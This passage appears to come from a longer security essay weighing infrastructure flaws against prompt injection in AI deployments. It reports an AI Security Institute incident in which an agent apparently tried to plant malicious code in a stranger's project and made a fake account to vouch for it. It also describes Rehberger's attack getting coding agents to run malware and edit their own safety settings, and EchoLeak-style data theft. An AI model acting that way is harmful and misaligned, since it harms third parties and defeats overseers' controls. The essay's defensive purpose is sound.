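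No successes in 720 attempts is an impressive result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. When nothing succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the usual 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/*n*, or 0.4% here. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can send thousands of messages. The attempts were also variations on 72 scenarios, so they provide less evidence about attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

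In late August, Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, that worked about 80% of the time. He got the agent to download an archive and run ordinary-looking code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's command. A reader pointed out to Willison that Claude had not followed any hidden instructions, and Willison agreed that this was not a classic prompt injection. The attack was closer to the booby-trapped model files that McInerney warned about.

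OpenAI has taken a different approach with Lockdown Mode, which became available to many ChatGPT users in June 2026. It limits the network requests that could carry stolen data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still affect ChatGPT's answers. Willison preferred this to defences that rely on a model's judgement, because an attacker can't use injected text to override a network rule.

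### How much of the fourth premise survives

McInerney could reply that permissions and tool design caused most of the damage in these cases. Willison's analysis supports this. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out, and removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Cline's attacker needed both an agent that could run commands and a file store shared by two jobs. Salvati's exception for companies that had made a serious mistake is also consistent with this reply, and he predicted in the 2024 podcast that organizations would connect models to more and more systems.

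This is a good argument for limiting what agents can do, but it doesn't support the fourth premise, that model-level attacks seldom yield as much as attacks on tools. The damage from a flaw in MLflow also depends on permissions, and nobody concludes that the flaw is unimportant. If that dependence makes prompt injection less serious, it should make the flaws McInerney cares about equally less serious. Salvati's exception is also very large if it covers every company that lets an agent read outside text and run commands, since people buy coding agents for those abilities.

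The premise holds for a chatbot that can only write replies and has no access to private data, but not for an agent that can run commands on a machine that stores many credentials. For the many systems in between, a company has to compare what its agents can access with what its servers can.

A weaker version of the premise, that attackers succeed more often against infrastructure than against models, has better support. Intruders compromised hundreds of Ray clusters in the first ShadowRay campaign alone, while most published prompt injections were demonstrations by researchers. This may be partly because infrastructure failures are easier for outsiders to see. Anyone can scan the internet for exposed Ray servers, but outsiders have no comparable way to find out which companies' assistants have leaked an email.

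### When the model and the infrastructure fail together

Some failures don't fit McInerney's distinction between infrastructure and model. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when some of them targeted real people and organizations. Willison reported that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of their developers' safeguards. In 122 test runs, the institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet.

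In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 apparently mistook a stranger's open-source project for part of the test. It tried to add malicious code to the project and created a second account to pose as another person and vouch for the change. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

Nobody had hijacked the model, so this was not a model-level attack in McInerney's sense. A closed network would have kept the agents away from strangers, which supports his emphasis on infrastructure. But the internet connection alone did not cause the incident, and a more cautious model might have checked whether the project belonged to the test. The institute was unsure how far Mythos 5 recognized that it was dealing with real people.

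## What he advises organizations to do

### Starting from an engineer's laptop

McInerney's main proposal is a penetration test that begins inside the company. On The MLSecOps Podcast in spring 2024, he suggested giving testers a machine learning engineer's standard laptop, connecting it to the part of the network the engineers use, and telling them to get as far as they can. The test starts there because a phishing email might be enough to let an intruder in, and it shows what that intruder could do next.

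He wanted to find the small open-source servers that engineers set up to make their work easier, often without the security team's knowledge. Testers working from the internet would miss any servers hidden by a firewall. Those with an engineer's laptop can test the servers directly and can also find overly broad permissions, such as a saved key that opens far more cloud storage than the engineer needs.

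McInerney, a former penetration tester, introduced his proposal for penetration testing with the words "we may be biased here". The proposal is still good, but a test only finds weaknesses that exist when it is run. A company that tested its network once a year would probably have learned too late about the MLflow flaw that attackers exploited in August 2026.

McInerney suggested giving engineers a week to install everything they needed, rather than banning the tools. The security team would then test it all and decide what the engineers could keep. This lets engineers work quickly and gives the testers a real system to examine, but untested software runs during that week, perhaps with real data and passwords. The company could reduce this risk by running the trial on an isolated network with temporary credentials.

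Engineers also keep installing things after the week ends. At the pace Gallatin described, they would keep a team of penetration testers permanently busy, so a company needs a cheaper way to track what they install between tests.

### Keeping track of tools and models

Most of McInerney's advice to organizations comes from his October 2024 article for Dark Reading. Its title mentions four ways to address zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. But a repost dated 17 October 2024 and the copy on Protect AI's website both contain only the same two recommendations. These cover four practices (an inventory, continuous scanning, regular audits and automated security tools), which may be the four ways in the title.

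McInerney advises organizations to keep a machine learning bill of materials, a list of all the machine learning libraries and models they use. To be useful in an emergency, the list should also record each item's version and where it runs. Once someone reports a flaw, the company can use the list to find which servers to fix, though the list can't reveal unreported flaws. Such a list would have helped in 2023, when MLflow's security fix was easy to miss.

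An inventory may omit the servers McInerney worried about. Salvati said on the podcast that organizations rarely know even what is running on their laptops. Version numbers also don't show how software is configured, so in 2024 an inventory could have listed an up-to-date copy of Ray without showing that its cluster accepted commands from anyone who could reach it.

McInerney recommended scanning both models and the systems around them. His reasons for including models are clearest in *Unlocking Bug Bounty Success*, an undated post for bug hunters. The post describes Keras models with hidden code. It also describes a flaw involving GGUF, another model file format, in which a malformed header could make the loading program write outside the memory it had set aside. A company can look for hidden code in the Keras file, but it also has to update the program that loads GGUF files.

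Scanners miss some hostile files. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, warned that people were still uploading malicious models to popular sharing sites without triggering security checks. It added that the effectiveness of security tools for AI can be hard to verify.

Regular audits can find what an automated scan misses, such as a server that requires no login. McInerney also told security chiefs to watch huntr's Hacktivity page, which listed the flaws its members had found. If a tool they used had many reports, they might hear of a problem before their scanner could detect it. This was sensible advice in 2024, but huntr no longer takes reports about open-source software, so companies now need to follow each project's own security notices and CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

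### Protecting an MLflow server

McInerney's most specific advice concerned MLflow, which had no login in early 2023. He told Constantin that the safest arrangement was to keep MLflow on a company's internal network, in a segment open only to people who needed it, and behind a proxy that asked for a username and password. A proxy is a program that receives each request first and decides whether to pass it on. He suggested nginx, a common web server that can act as a proxy.

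The internal network keeps out strangers on the internet, while the separate segment stops someone who has broken into, say, a receptionist's computer. The proxy stops anyone who reaches the segment but doesn't have the password. Constantin reported that almost none of the MLflow servers on the public internet had such a proxy.

McInerney said he could "hardly call this a safe deployment". Anyone with legitimate access, or an intruder who stole the password, could still download other people's models.

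The proxy is still useful even though MLflow now has an optional login. In 2026, MLflow's own login check missed some addresses. A proxy that checked every request would have protected them, as long as strangers couldn't reach MLflow directly.

### Testing the model

McInerney distinguished testing the model from penetration testing the network. Open-source tools can send a model many jailbreaks and prompt injections and record which ones work. He thought companies should probably run such tests but said the model was "probably not where you're gonna get hacked". He thought an ordinary penetration test of the engineers' network would reveal more.

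That order suits a simple chatbot better than an agent, because neither test, as he described them, covers how the model and its tools work together. Testing the model might show that it obeys a hostile email but not what it could then do, and testing the network might not involve email at all. To find out what the agent could do, testers need to send hostile messages to a working copy of it, with its usual permissions but dummy data, and watch where the data goes.

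### How the measures work together

Suppose a company runs MLflow on an internal server and trains models on a Ray cluster. It also has an agent that reads employees' email, searches shared documents and can send messages. McInerney's measures would affect three kinds of attacker differently:

| Measure | Stranger on the internet | Intruder on an engineer's laptop | Sender of a hostile email |
|---|---|---|---|
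| Internal network and separate segment | Blocks direct access to MLflow and Ray | Little effect | Doesn't stop the injection |
| Login proxy for MLflow | Blocks access if the firewall fails | Helps only if the password isn't on the laptop | No effect |
| Inventory, scanning and prompt patching | Closes known flaws and catches some hostile model files | Closes known flaws | No effect |
| Penetration test from the laptop | May reveal weaknesses a stranger could use | Shows what to fix | No effect unless it includes the agent |
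| Test of the model | No effect | No effect | May show that the attack works |

A stranger can attack either server without connecting to it directly, so the first column is less reassuring than it looks. An engineer might download a doctored model, or open a malicious web page while running an old version of Ray. Scanning and patching matter because the firewall will not stop an attack that an engineer unknowingly brings inside.

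Separating the network does little against an intruder on an engineer's laptop, because the engineer needs access. The company has to limit what the intruder gains. If MLflow's cloud key opens only the folder of saved models, the intruder may steal the models but not the customer database. A Ray cluster needs similar limits on the machines and data it can reach, because anyone allowed to submit jobs can run code on it.

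An agent assigned to read company email will read a hostile email that arrives through the normal mail system, and that email might contain hidden instructions to find a contract and send it to an outsider. Patching MLflow would not prevent this. Keeping the agent away from MLflow and Ray would limit the damage, but the agent could still access the documents and send them.

Salvati mentioned controls on outgoing traffic as part of basic security. These would stop some thefts but might not have stopped EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Okta, which sells access-management software, pointed out that Copilot was allowed to take every step in the attack. It could open the company's files and contact the trusted Microsoft domains through which the data left.

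### Least privilege for agents

McInerney's guest Gavin Klondike suggests the measures that would help most with the email agent. The second part of their interview, which The MLSecOps Podcast released on 14 May 2025, covers least-privilege APIs and out-of-band authentication as defences for agents. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access the task requires. McInerney applied the same principle to people in 2023, when he said only those who needed MLflow should be able to reach it.

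For the email agent, the company could provide an API that reads one employee's inbox and saves drafts but has no command for sending them. Injected text could still produce a misleading summary or a bad draft, but it could not make the agent send a message through that API. The company would also have to block other ways for data to leave, such as web links that transmit it when they load on the employee's screen.

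Out-of-band authentication means confirming an action through a separate channel. If the agent did need to send messages, the employee could approve each one in a phone app the agent could not control, so an attacker could not get a message approved by emailing the agent.

People may approve requests without reading them closely, though. In SE Radio's August 2026 podcast *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents*, Corbridge put least privilege and the separation of privileges first among defences. He recommended human approval for irreversible actions but acknowledged that it was contentious and didn't scale. The study in which most paid developers let a dangerous command through supports his caution. If an agent can do its job without sending messages, removing that ability is safer than asking someone to approve each message.

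### Comparison with official guidance

Government agencies now recommend much of what McInerney proposed. The closest match is the Australian Signals Directorate's 2025 guidance on the AI supply chain, which it published with agencies from seven other countries and updated in March 2026. The guidance calls for an AI bill of materials, scanning, audits of software components, segmented networks and least privilege. The agencies also agree with him that much of the danger is familiar, writing that most risks to machine learning infrastructure "mirror those found in conventional cyber systems".

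McInerney would let engineers install their tools and examine them a week later, whereas the agencies want companies to quarantine and test outside data before bringing it into their systems. Testing first is slower but safer, and a company could combine the two approaches by treating McInerney's week as the quarantine. The agencies also recommend a registry of approved models, with a check of each new version before anyone uses it. They recommend file formats that can't carry executable code, which would prevent some of the attacks that scanners are meant to detect.

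The guidance covers infrastructure, poisoned training data, and inputs designed to fool a model. It does not rank infrastructure above models, and leaves each organization to set priorities according to its own risks.

CISA was one of six agencies from five countries that wrote separate guidance on agents, released on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the agencies advise organizations to handle AI security within their existing security programmes. Salvati made much the same point in 2024, when he said that AI security mostly involved the same problems the industry had faced for 20 years.

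But the agencies take prompt injection more seriously than McInerney did on the podcast. One of their first examples is a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They say that controls on an agent's inputs can only "partially mitigate" common risks, and they recommend minimal privileges, isolation and human approval before high-impact actions. They would also forbid agents to change their own privileges, which would block Rehberger's trick of getting coding agents to edit their own safety settings. They also advise penetration tests aimed specifically at agents' behaviour, which McInerney's two kinds of test don't cover.

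The agencies go further and tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information. By that standard, the company in the example should not give its agent access to confidential email and documents, even if it carefully limits what the agent can send.

How much of McInerney's list a company needs depends on what it runs. The *AI Security Overview* from the AI Exchange of OWASP, a non-profit known for its web security guides, makes this distinction. A company that trains its own models is responsible for the training data and the systems that process it, and one that runs somebody else's model must secure and patch the servers. Both have good reason to follow McInerney's advice. A company that only rents a model through an online service may have no MLflow server or Ray cluster to protect, but it still decides what the model can read and which tools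 it can use.
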